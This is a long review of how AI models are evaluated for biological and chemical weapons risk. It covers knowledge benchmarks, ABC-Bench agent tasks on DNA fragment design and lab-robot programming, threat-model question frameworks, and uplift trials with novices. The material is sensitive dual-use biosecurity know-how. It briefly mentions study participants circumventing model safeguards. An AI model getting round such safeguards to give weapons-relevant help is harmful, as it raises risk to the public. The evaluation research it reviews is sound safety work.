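Scores have continued to rise. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61%, roughly three points more than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio switched off OpenAI's biological safety filters and didn't count questions the model refused, so the figure measures what the model knows, not what an ordinary user could get from it. The model did equally well on VCT-v2, a revision that makes it harder to find answers by shortcuts, so the shortcuts SecureBio removed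 probably explain little of its score.

According to SecureBio, models score much higher than virologists on the test because the marking key records a consensus among several experts, which any one expert often misses. The models have read papers, patents and online forums from the whole field, and have become good at reproducing what its specialists would agree on. In a few cases, though, several models consistently disagreed with the key. It is hard to know which is right, because the experts who would normally decide do worse on the test than the models.

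SecureBio partly accepts the objection that anyone able to ask such detailed questions must already be an expert, but argues that tutorials, manuals and AI models can get a beginner to the point where an experiment fails, which is where the VCT begins. This is plausible, but the test can't confirm it, because the virologists who wrote the questions described the problem clearly, whereas a beginner might leave out the one detail that mattered.

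### When models reach the top of the scale

A test is *saturated* when models do so well on it that evaluators can no longer learn much from it. When Li and colleagues introduced WMDP, they wrote that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. WMDP is therefore a rule-out test, in the terms used earlier, and it was useful for as long as models scored poorly on it.

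Reflection, an American AI company, found a small example of a misleadingly low score while preparing its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The instructions for several tests put a dollar sign before the space for the answer. Some models copied the sign, and the marking software treated their answers as missing. Reflection fixed this by removing the sign before marking. It also counted refusals as wrong answers on these tests, which may also make scores misleadingly low.

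Reflection compared Beam with twelve other models that anyone can download, using only questions without images. The tests were VCT-v2 and three others from SecureBio. One covers practical work with dangerous human pathogens, another covers general molecular biology, and the third, World-Class Biology, has advanced problems that require written answers. For these three, SecureBio gives a score higher than the median or average expert's.

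| Test | Questions used | Expert reference | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT-v2) | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 47.9% |

The best scores are all well below 100%, but these tests can no longer rule out much dangerous knowledge. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, even the weakest of the thirteen models scored 48.3%, and the top five scored within one point of each other.

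Whether to call such a test saturated depends on its purpose. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 described the VCT as saturated because the model had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8%. They were right that the test could still measure progress. But Anthropic had a point about ruling out danger, because the test can no longer offer reassurance about a model that outscores working virologists, even if the model still gets many questions wrong.

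Ho and Berg see two possible readings of the high scores. The tests may be informative, and AI may be beginning to bring biological weapons within some amateurs' reach. Or the tests may be misleading, because question sets almost never capture the complications of real work. Some of Reflection's own results support the second reading. The model Kimi K3 scored 60% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but in a small planning exercise, eight of the ten novices who used it scored zero. Researchers have also given the VCT and related tests to novices helped by a model, as in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Evaluators have begun asking AI agents to carry out single steps of the work themselves.

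### Why Epoch AI prefers the virology test

Ho and Berg judge the VCT to be much more informative about biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench. It tests tacit knowledge that would be useful in practice to someone making an animal virus, and its questions are hard even for specialists. The other two mostly test information that anyone can look up.

They criticize WMDP because many of its questions read like a science quiz, and they suspect this is because its authors mainly wanted to study unlearning. Li and colleagues' own results support the criticism. When they made one small model forget hazardous biology, its WMDP biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, and its score on an ordinary virology exam fell from 52.4% to 22.9%. At least for that method and that model, the knowledge that WMDP measures was hard to separate from what a student learns in a virology course. *Artificial intelligence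 and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that a lower score doesn't show that unlearning has removed a hazardous capability completely or permanently.

Ho and Berg object that the mistakes in ProtocolQA are artificial. A scientist altered published instructions, and the model has to find the alteration, but an attacker could download the correct version. This seems a fair criticism of the original questions but less damaging to the general idea, because people also make mistakes while following correct instructions, and tracing a bad result to its cause is a useful skill in either case. The successor test partly meets the objection, since some of its protocols have never been published.

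Like every written test, the VCT can't measure physical tacit knowledge, such as the steadiness and timing that a person acquires by repeating a procedure. Sceptics about AI and biological weapons regard this knowledge as a central obstacle, along with access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg think the sceptics may overstate the importance of physical skill, because virologists don't usually rank it above the other obstacles and because plenty of tacit knowledge can be put into words. Li and colleagues had argued in 2024 that automated and contract laboratories could make equipment less of a barrier, and that some kinds of knowledge help a person get round it. Both replies are reasonable, but neither rests on a measurement. The VCT is the best of the three tests, but its results are still consistent with a model's advice making little difference in the laboratory.

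### Chemical and radiological tests

WMDP's chemistry section is the main public test of knowledge close to chemical weapons. It divides the subject into stages such as obtaining materials, synthesis, purification and deployment. Almost a third of the original 412 questions covered general knowledge, and some stages had very few questions, with only 20 on purification. If a model answers 60% of 20 questions correctly, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so the test provides little evidence about which stage a model is weak at.

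Chemistry scores have risen more than biology scores, from GPT-4's 59.7% in 2024 to a best of 76.5% in Meta's comparison and 78.2% in Reflection's. It isn't clear how worrying that is, because Ho and Berg's chart lists no human baseline for WMDP's chemistry questions, though it draws on baselines for many of the biology tests. Without one, nobody can tell whether a trained chemist would score above or below 78%.

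Many other public tests cover chemistry, and *ChemArgus* (2026) surveys a number of them, but they measure general ability and don't concentrate on weapons. GPT-4 already matched or exceeded estimated human performance on large parts of one of them. Chemistry also seems to have no public counterpart to the VCT, with questions drawn from specialists' own failed experiments. Developers who want to know whether a model could troubleshoot dangerous chemistry therefore have to write a test themselves or pay someone to write one.

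Very little is public about how AI is tested for knowledge of radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Meta said it ran tests covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials on its Llama 4 models, but according to Ho and Berg, the only detail it gave was that they included red teaming. Reflection's four risk categories include neither radiological nor nuclear weapons. Anthropic leaves both to the US government. Secrecy law is a weaker explanation for the silence on radiological weapons than on nuclear ones, because much of the relevant science is ordinary radiation physics. Developers may consider the risk from AI smaller for radiological weapons, but they have published too little for anyone to judge.

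### What secret questions cost

Apart from the information hazard, test questions are best kept private because any that appear on the web may end up in the training data of later models, which can then answer from memory. This affects harmless tests as well. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's recent Bio-Probe test, in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the answers can't have been in any model's training data. It will lose much of its value once the academics publish them.

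When a test is kept secret, outsiders cannot check it or run it on another company's model. When Ho and Berg wrote, nobody outside the companies could say how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done on Anthropic's private tests, although the two companies' models were about equally capable. Developers also have some incentive to test lightly or report little, because a worrying result brings extra safeguards and delay.

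Companies also withhold details that could hardly help an attacker. Ho and Berg give an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which covers a trial of how much the model helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that, or 125%. The report didn't state whether scores could exceed 100%, and if they couldn't, no model could have crossed the threshold.

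SecureBio's arrangement avoids some of these problems. It publicly describes its tests, including the scoring rules and expert baselines, but doesn't post the full sets of questions. Developers such as Reflection can run the tests on their own models, which makes scores from different companies comparable. SecureBio also tests some models before release. It received GPT-6.2 Astra, including a version without biological safeguards, about three weeks before the public did. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, while SecureBio kept control of the method and published a technical report afterwards. Outsiders still can't inspect the marking keys, however. This matters for the VCT because checking the questions on which the models and the key disagree would show whether the models or the virologists had made the mistake.

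## Testing single steps of a longer process

Making a biological weapon takes many stages, some of which involve the same work as ordinary research. Evaluators can test a model on one of those stages, using harmless materials or a computer simulation, without working on a weapon. A partial-step probe like this can be more demanding than a written test because the model has to produce something that either works or doesn't, such as a program for a laboratory robot.

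Evaluators choose which stages to test by starting from a threat model. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree tries to make a tightly controlled pathogen, and its main obstacle is specialised laboratory technique. An evaluator who accepts this account would test whether an AI model gives expert advice on technique that a beginner could follow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which OpenAI divides the making of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI tests for sensitive information at each stage.

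### From a threat model to test questions

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025), which the firms Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group published in December 2025, describes in detail how to turn a threat model into a test. The framework covers only bacterial weapons and has five levels, each more specific than the one above.

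| Level | What it contains | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Category | A broad area of activity, such as production | 9 |
| Element | One part of a category | 27 |
| Task | Something an attacker would have to do, or would benefit from doing | 117 |
| Query | A question an attacker might ask in order to do it | 1,361 |
| Prompt | The exact words that the evaluator gives the model | 1,010 |

The categories run from deciding to seek a biological weapon, through acquisition and production, to delivery. One category, avoiding detection, applies throughout. Ten biosecurity experts, some of whom had worked for bodies such as the FBI and the White House science office, reviewed a draft and then listed the tasks. They also marked each task as essential or helpful. Only the essential tasks can help rule out a danger, because an attacker can skip the others.

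Seven specialists and eight people with little or no biological training wrote the queries. The team wanted both groups because a beginner and a government weapons scientist would ask very different questions. It then cut the original 2,991 queries to 1,361 by removing duplicates, questions about terrorism in general and questions that anyone could easily answer without AI.

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts and kept 1,010. They dropped any that an ordinary web search could easily answer, reasoning that a model which only repeats what a search engine finds gives an attacker no uplift. This is a sensible way to choose questions, but a good answer to one of them is still weaker evidence than an uplift study would provide.

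Sorting questions by stage can reveal differences that a total score hides. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a test with ten groups of ten questions. One model gets four right in every group, for a total of 40. Another gets everything right in five groups and nothing in the rest, for a total of 50. If the groups were stages of an attack, the second model would be an excellent guide to half of the stages and useless for the rest, but the totals wouldn't show this.

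Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, tried the questions on one unnamed model. Fifteen experts rated 942 of its answers. Average accuracy was 7.3 out of 10, but average completeness was only 4.8. On their scale, a 4 means an answer contains some of the relevant steps but probably not enough to carry out the task. About 10% of the answers passed the lower of two thresholds for hazard, accuracy and completeness at once. The results were similar in all nine categories, and the model's overall grade was B+ or A−, depending on the threshold.

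One part of that grade is doubtful. It is based on the share of answers that were either hazardous or both accurate and complete, which the paper reports as 47.6% overall but 75.9% to 94.4% within the nine categories. The overall share can't be lower than the share in every category, so one of the tables must contain a mistake or use a different definition. On the category figures, the model would have earned an F for this measure instead of a C.

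The grade also doesn't depend on the order of the stages. It depends on the share of answers above each threshold, so a model that helped a little at every stage could receive the same grade as one that solved a single crucial stage. The team chose the word "schema" over the usual "chain" because attackers can go back to an earlier stage or take a different route, but the scoring doesn't yet take this into account.

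Dividing an attack into stages creates an information hazard, because an ordered list of tasks might serve as a blueprint. The firms therefore show their list of 117 tasks only to vetted users, and they withheld the details of four categories from the public paper.

### ABC-Bench

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on practical computer work, not just on questions. Agents are models that can run programs, search the web and use other software over many steps. Most of the team worked at SecureBio. Large AI companies already use the benchmark before they release a model.

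DNA synthesis companies can only make pieces up to a certain length. In the Fragment Design task, the agent must divide a longer sequence into pieces that a company could make and a laboratory could join. In the Liquid Handling Robot task, the agent writes a program that makes an inexpensive laboratory robot join the pieces. A third task concerns the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders, and models generally did worse on it or refused it.

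A computer scores each submission from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria, with partial credit. A program for a robot, for example, has to calculate the right volumes, load the right equipment, move the right liquids and keep them at the right temperature. Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each task. For comparison, they hired biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work, and at least two years of Python programming. The biologists had up to five hours per task and could not use AI.

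| | Fragment Design | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' average | 0.33 (12 people) | 0.20 (9 people) |
| Lowest of the eight models | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Highest of the eight models | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even the weakest model did far better than the average expert. However, these scores exclude refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 58% of the attempts in Fragment Design, so its perfect score there covers only the other 42%.

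The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the experts. A biologist designing DNA fragments would normally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand, but the test required a Python program, and several experts made coding errors. The experts earned a flat $200 per task and got no early feedback that might have prompted them to spend longer checking their work. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* acknowledges that the experts fell behind most consistently on coding. The results are good evidence that agents write this kind of program better than most biologists do, but weaker evidence that the agents understand the biology better.

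A program that passes on a computer might still fail in a laboratory, so Liu and colleagues tried the robot task in one. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the instructions for a commercial DNA-joining kit and photographs of the robot's deck. A human assistant set everything up and passed the error message back to the model when a program wouldn't run. Sequencing confirmed that all three experiments joined the DNA correctly. However, the test was about as easy as a real experiment can be, because the DNA was a sample that the manufacturer includes because it should work.

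### An AI-designed improvement to a harmless procedure

OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to test whether a model could improve a laboratory procedure by learning from results. They chose cloning, a routine technique in which biologists insert a gene into a small ring of DNA and get bacteria to take it up and copy it. They used a harmless gene that makes bacteria glow green. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5's changes produced 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA.

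The procedure has two steps, joining the DNA and getting it into the bacteria. For the first step, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations in each of five rounds. Scientists carried them out, and the best results went into the next round's prompt. The wording of the prompts stayed fixed and nobody gave the model ideas, so the changes can be attributed to GPT-5. For the second step, GPT-5 proposed 13 variations in a single batch, and the scientists took the best.

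GPT-5's change to the joining step combined two proteins that, as far as OpenAI knows, nobody had used together in a laboratory method. The change improved that step 2.6-fold, and the result got worse when the team left out one or both proteins. Most of the total gain came from the other step, where a simple change in handling the bacteria improved the result 36-fold.

In the early rounds, the scientists measured each variation only once. When they retested the top eight joining reactions more carefully, many of the gains shrank, as usually happens when someone picks the highest of many noisy measurements. The 79-fold figure is more reliable because it comes from three independent repeats.

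OpenAI didn't ask biologists to improve the same procedure with the same number of attempts, so we can't tell from the study how much better GPT-5 was than a person. The study also began with a commercial method that already worked and had experienced staff to carry it out, whereas a beginner more often struggles to get a procedure to work at all. The team separately tested a robot on an earlier version of the procedure. The relative improvement was nearly the same with the robot as with human scientists (2.1-fold against 2.4-fold), but the robot grew only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies. This suggests that even in a routine procedure, results depend a lot on how well someone handles the materials.

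Laboratory experiments like this are slow, and OpenAI has since built LabWorkBench, a test that uses records of real experiments and needs no new lab work. A model has to connect changes in a procedure with their results. According to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*, the company's specialised biology model scored 63.2% and its general model, GPT-5.5, scored 55.8%.

### How the scores for single steps combine

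Liu and colleagues argue that tests that match the steps of a harmful process can be used together to estimate whether a model could complete the whole process. The separate scores are not enough on their own to make that estimate.

Suppose a process has five essential steps, and someone using a model succeeds at each step 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at some doesn't change the chance of success at the others, the chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. But the steps may not be independent, in which case the overall chance could be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

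To see why, imagine 100 attempts, in which each step goes wrong 20 times. If the same 20 attempts go wrong at every step, the other 80 succeed from start to finish. If each step goes wrong in a different 20 attempts, all 100 fail somewhere. In general, for *n* steps with success rates *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance *P* of completing all of them lies within these limits:

max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ *P* ≤ the smallest of *p*₁ to *p*ₙ

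The range narrows quickly as the scores rise.

| Success at each of five steps | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

The true figure could be higher or lower than the one that assumes the steps are independent. A careful person with a good laboratory will probably do well at every step and a careless one badly at most of them, which would bring the overall chance closer to the upper limit. A shortage of money or time lowers the overall chance, because an attacker who spends heavily on getting one step right has less left for the next.

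Testing a single essential step can help rule a danger out because the success rate on that step limits the success rate of the whole process. If people with a model succeed at an essential step only 5% of the time, they can't complete the process more than 5% of the time, however good the model is at everything else. To show that the danger is real, an evaluator would need high scores on every essential step.

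Evaluators can't use ABC-Bench's scores directly in this calculation, because the scores include partial credit. An average of 0.9 might mean that nine programs out of ten were perfect, or that every program met nine-tenths of the criteria and none would have worked. To estimate success on a longer process, evaluators would need to know how often a model met all the criteria in a single run.

### What separate scores leave out

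When evaluators test a step separately, they usually supply clean materials and a clear question. In a real process, the agent has to work with whatever the previous step produced. Its chance of success at a step therefore depends on everything that has happened so far, and can be lower than its score on a separate test.

In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on a harmless subject. They gave coding agents a seven-stage analysis that starts with videos of fruit flies and ends with a statistical result. The agents reliably passed several stages separately, but none produced a correct final result when doing all seven. None could do the first stage, tracking the flies, even as a separate task, so this failure is not very surprising. More tellingly, agents also got worse at some stages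 they had usually passed, although the researchers marked those stages without regard to earlier mistakes. Horstmann and colleagues suspect that the agents had trouble following long instructions and staying focused on a long task. The agents used models from early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6, and newer ones may well do better.

RAND, an American research organisation, saw something similar with software for studying and designing proteins. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) asked seven models which program was right for a given job, and many scored about 80%. Every model, including those that rarely refused, did worse when the same kind of question was part of a realistic task. When agents had to run two of the programs, they often failed because they mishandled data or lost track of the task while working alone. In *Frontier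 AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum expects agents to coordinate several such programs across whole projects, so this weakness may matter less in future.

Separate scores can also make a model look less capable than it is, because most tests allow one attempt and most real projects allow several. In the five-step example, if tries are independent, a second try at each step would raise the success rate per step from 80% to 96% and the chance of completing all five from 33% to about 82%. Liu and colleagues saw this effect in their robot experiments, where the model wrote working programs more often in the laboratory than in the simulation, probably because somebody kept showing it the error messages until the program ran.

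A second try helps only if the person knows the first one failed. Software that fails usually produces an error message, but a failed experiment may look much like a successful one. The agents in the fruit fly study struggled most when they had no fixed standard for judging their own work. They sometimes checked it by looking at images, as a scientist would, but mostly failed to interpret them.

Evaluators tend to omit steps that are hazardous, that involve physical work or that a computer can't mark, so the steps they do test aren't a fair sample of the process. An agent can complete most of ABC-Bench by writing code, and SecureBio says the benchmark covers a "narrow slice" of what an attacker would need. Ackerman and colleagues point out that a model may be better or worse with the harmless bacteria used as substitutes than with dangerous ones, because scientists have published different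 kinds of information about the two. The list of steps is also partly guesswork because, as far as the firms know, nobody who worked on their framework has planned or carried out a biological attack.

The process may also contain a bottleneck that no model affects, such as obtaining a controlled pathogen or doing delicate work by hand. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of getting past the bottleneck and a 33% chance of completing everything else without AI. If a model raised the 33% to 100%, the overall chance would triple from 0.33% to 1%, assuming the two are independent, but 99 in 100 attempts would still fail. Laboratory trials with human participants can measure some of these bottlenecks.

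A bottleneck may not last, either. If automated laboratories or a careless supplier raised the attacker's chance at that step from 1% to 50%, the overall chance would also rise to 50%, even though the model and its test scores had not changed.

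## Measuring how much AI helps novices on paper and computer tasks

Tests of single steps, like most written tests, measure what a model can do alone. Developers also need to know what a person with little training could do with a model's help. A novice might ask the wrong questions or believe a bad answer, and might have found the same information without AI. Uplift studies measure how much difference the model makes. Most published studies use written or computer tasks, which are cheaper and safer than laboratory trials.

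### How an uplift study works

Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups. The *control group* may use the internet but no AI. The *treatment group* may also use one or more AI models. Everyone does the same tasks under the same time limit. The researchers then compare an outcome they chose beforehand, such as the share of correct answers or an expert's score for a written plan. Random assignment makes it likely that the two groups are similar in skill and effort, so a large difference in the outcome is probably due to the AI.

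Uplift can be a ratio (the treatment group's result divided by the control group's) or a difference (the treatment group's result minus the control group's). Suppose one model raises the share of people who succeed from 5% to 10%, and another raises it from 40% to 80%. Both ratios are 2, but out of every 100 people who try, the first model adds 5 successes and the second adds 40. The difference alone can also mislead. A rise from 1% to 6% is five percentage points, and so is a rise from 90% to 95%, but the first means six times as many successes among people who would almost always fail without the model. A study should therefore report the ratio, the difference, and both groups' results.

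Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no units, which lets people compare studies that use different scales. The ratio works for percentages but less well for marks out of ten, because it depends on where the scale starts. Scores of 2 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 10 have a ratio of 2. If the graders had numbered the same scale from 0 to 9, the same work would have scored 1 and 3, and the ratio would be 3.

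An average score can hide how many people become able to do something dangerous, which is what matters most for safety. If the average rises from 3 to 3.5, everybody may have improved slightly, or one person in ten may have gone from 3 to 8.

A difference between small groups may also be luck. Researchers usually call a result *statistically significant* if a difference that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when the model had no effect. The *power* of a study is its chance of getting a significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. With 25 people in each group, the power reaches 80% only for effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. An effect of 0.8 standard deviations would put the average person with a model ahead of nearly four-fifths of the control group. A study would need about 105 people in each group to have 95% power to detect an effect of half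 a standard deviation.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power because they think missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They also want a developer that claims a model is harmless to show that its effect lies within limits set in advance. A non-significant result doesn't show this, since a small enough study will find nothing significant whatever the model can do. By contrast, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour and not pursue statistical power at all. Such descriptions would help a developer design safeguards, but a company that has promised to act when uplift reaches a certain level needs a numerical estimate of it.

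*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies that AI helps. One of the first studies instead found slightly worse results with a model.

### The RAND and OpenAI studies of 2024

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had twelve teams of three at RAND play attackers and write plans for a biological attack. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two teams each also had one of two unnamed AI models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Eight experts in biology or security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

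Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. If the models had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time, so the result gives no sign of uplift. None of the plans was good enough to carry out. But the study had only four control teams, and its published statistics imply that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The study is reasonable evidence against a large benefit from those models but weak evidence against a modest one.

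The study also provides little evidence about novices, because most teams were meant to include someone with experience in biology and someone who knew how to use AI models. Mouton and colleagues added two teams with very little of either kind of experience. Both had a model, but their plans ranked last and third from last among the fifteen. A third extra team, skilled at getting round a model's safeguards, wrote the highest-scoring plan, but apparently because its members read scientific papers carefully. Only four experts scored that plan, and they skipped the formal discussion that had lowered the other scores. A team's make-up seemed to matter more than whether it had AI.

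OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 100 people who worked alone. Half were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people in each half to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other 25 to use only the internet. Everyone did five research tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat. OpenAI used different biological agents across the tasks to avoid teaching anyone a whole process.

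With GPT-4, the experts' average accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. Scores for completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41. The experts used a version of GPT-4 without refusals, while the students used the standard version and spent a good deal of time trying to get round its safeguards, so these results are not good evidence that experts gain more from AI than students do.

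OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. A study that makes many comparisons is likely to find a significant difference by luck, so the correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, for example, each would have to meet a threshold of 0.5%. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

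The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the correction "needless and inappropriate" and argued that a larger sample would probably have removed any doubt. He has a strong case, because accuracy was the obvious main outcome and OpenAI itself wrote that false negatives could be much worse than false positives in this kind of test. But corrections are meant to stop researchers from picking out the most striking result afterwards. Researchers can avoid the problem by naming one main outcome before they collect data.

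Every participant in such a study learns something about making biological threats, so a larger sample carries more risk. OpenAI limited the number of participants partly for this reason. It also restricted the study to US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement.

Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected to OpenAI's scoring. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in the same part of the task, and so could score about the same as someone who had found nothing. A real process can also fail because of one missed step, but the rule hides some of the help a model gives. Walsh also thought RAND and OpenAI had both overstated their conclusions, because they had measured whether people could find information or write a plan, not whether they could make a weapon.

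### Anthropic's plan-writing trials

Anthropic later ran several trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the treatment group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts marked the plans against a detailed list of criteria. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the trial for the Claude 4 models used groups of eight to ten people hired through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte marked their plans. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, listed no such trial for the other six companies it assessed.

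Vaccaro and colleagues collected the ratios that Anthropic published:

| Published in the report on | Model that participants used | Uplift ratio | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | No |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | No |

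The internet-only group in the Claude 4 trial scored 25%, so a ratio of 2.5 means that people with Claude Opus 4 scored about 63%. That 38-point rise is much better evidence of uplift than either 2024 study found, but the ratio was only half the fivefold increase Anthropic had set as its threshold.

The ratios are not precise enough to rank the models with much confidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 2.1 in one trial and 1.5 in the next, a difference more than half as large as the gap between it and Claude Opus 4 in the second trial. With groups of this size, replacing a few participants could change the result considerably. For the same reason, the fact that Claude Sonnet 4's ratio of 1.7 wasn't statistically significant isn't evidence that the model is safe.

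Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) emphasises that people with the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, also made far fewer critical mistakes in their plans. Anthropic treats the results as an update to RAND's, since models had improved greatly between 2023 and 2025. That improvement probably explains part of the difference in results, but the study design had also changed. Anthropic's participants used a model without safeguards, whereas RAND's had to deal with refusals. Anthropic also calls such trials "imperfect proxies" for real attempts.

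Later trials used different tasks. For plans to reconstruct a virus, the table by Vaccaro and colleagues gives ratios of 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. In 2026 Anthropic published two more trials in its report on Claude Mythos Preview. In one, on virology protocols, people who used the new model averaged 4.3 critical failures, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of unofficial notes on the report. The average was 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.5, and nobody produced a complete protocol. These figures compare models with each other, so they don't measure uplift over working without AI. Oddly, people did better with Opus 4.5 than with its successor, perhaps again because the groups were small.

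### A longer study with eight sets of tasks

The most detailed public study of novices is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer). Zhang, Knight and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, released it in February 2026. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, mostly from subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months. The other 47 had a science or engineering background and could program in Python, and most did one coding task each.

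The participants worked on eight sets of tasks. Six consisted of written questions: the Virology Capabilities Test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, World-Class Biology, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test. The other two were ABC-Bench and a virology design exercise. The time limit was 90 minutes for most of the multiple-choice tasks, five hours for ABC-Bench, six for World-Class Biology and thirteen for the virology exercise.

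People in this study's treatment group could use several models and check one against another, whereas earlier studies gave each person one model. Their options included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a Google tool that searches the web and writes research reports. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from 2.63 to 6.87. But 4.16 is an *odds ratio*. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, which agrees with the paper's other summary, that accuracy rose from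 about 5% to over 17%. Accuracy itself was therefore about three and a half times as high with AI, not four. That is still a large gain, and even the bottom of the interval is well above 1, the odds ratio that would mean no effect.

The results for separate tasks show again why a ratio and a difference are both useful.

| Task set | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
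| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | +22.6 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | +30.9 points |
| ABC-Bench, Fragment Design | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | +61.1 points |
| Long virology exercise | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 points |

The Virology Capabilities Test has the highest ratio but a much smaller difference than Fragment Design. On the ABC-Bench task about DNA suppliers' checks, both groups scored zero, so the ratio is undefined.

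Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets. The exception was the long virology exercise, where the two groups were statistically similar. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave everybody the key scientific paper, and finding it is one way a model would have helped. They also accidentally left part of the instructions out of the human version, so this result is hard to interpret.

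On four of the sets, Zhang and colleagues also compared the novices with experts who used the internet but no AI. The novices with AI scored higher on three of them, including the Virology Capabilities Test (27.7% against 22.2%) and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (41.3% against 31.0%). The experts scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (32.5% against 25.3%). However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90 on these tests. Some of the novices' lead may be due to the extra time, although the scores of novices without AI mostly stayed flat as they spent more time.

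#### Why the models often did better alone

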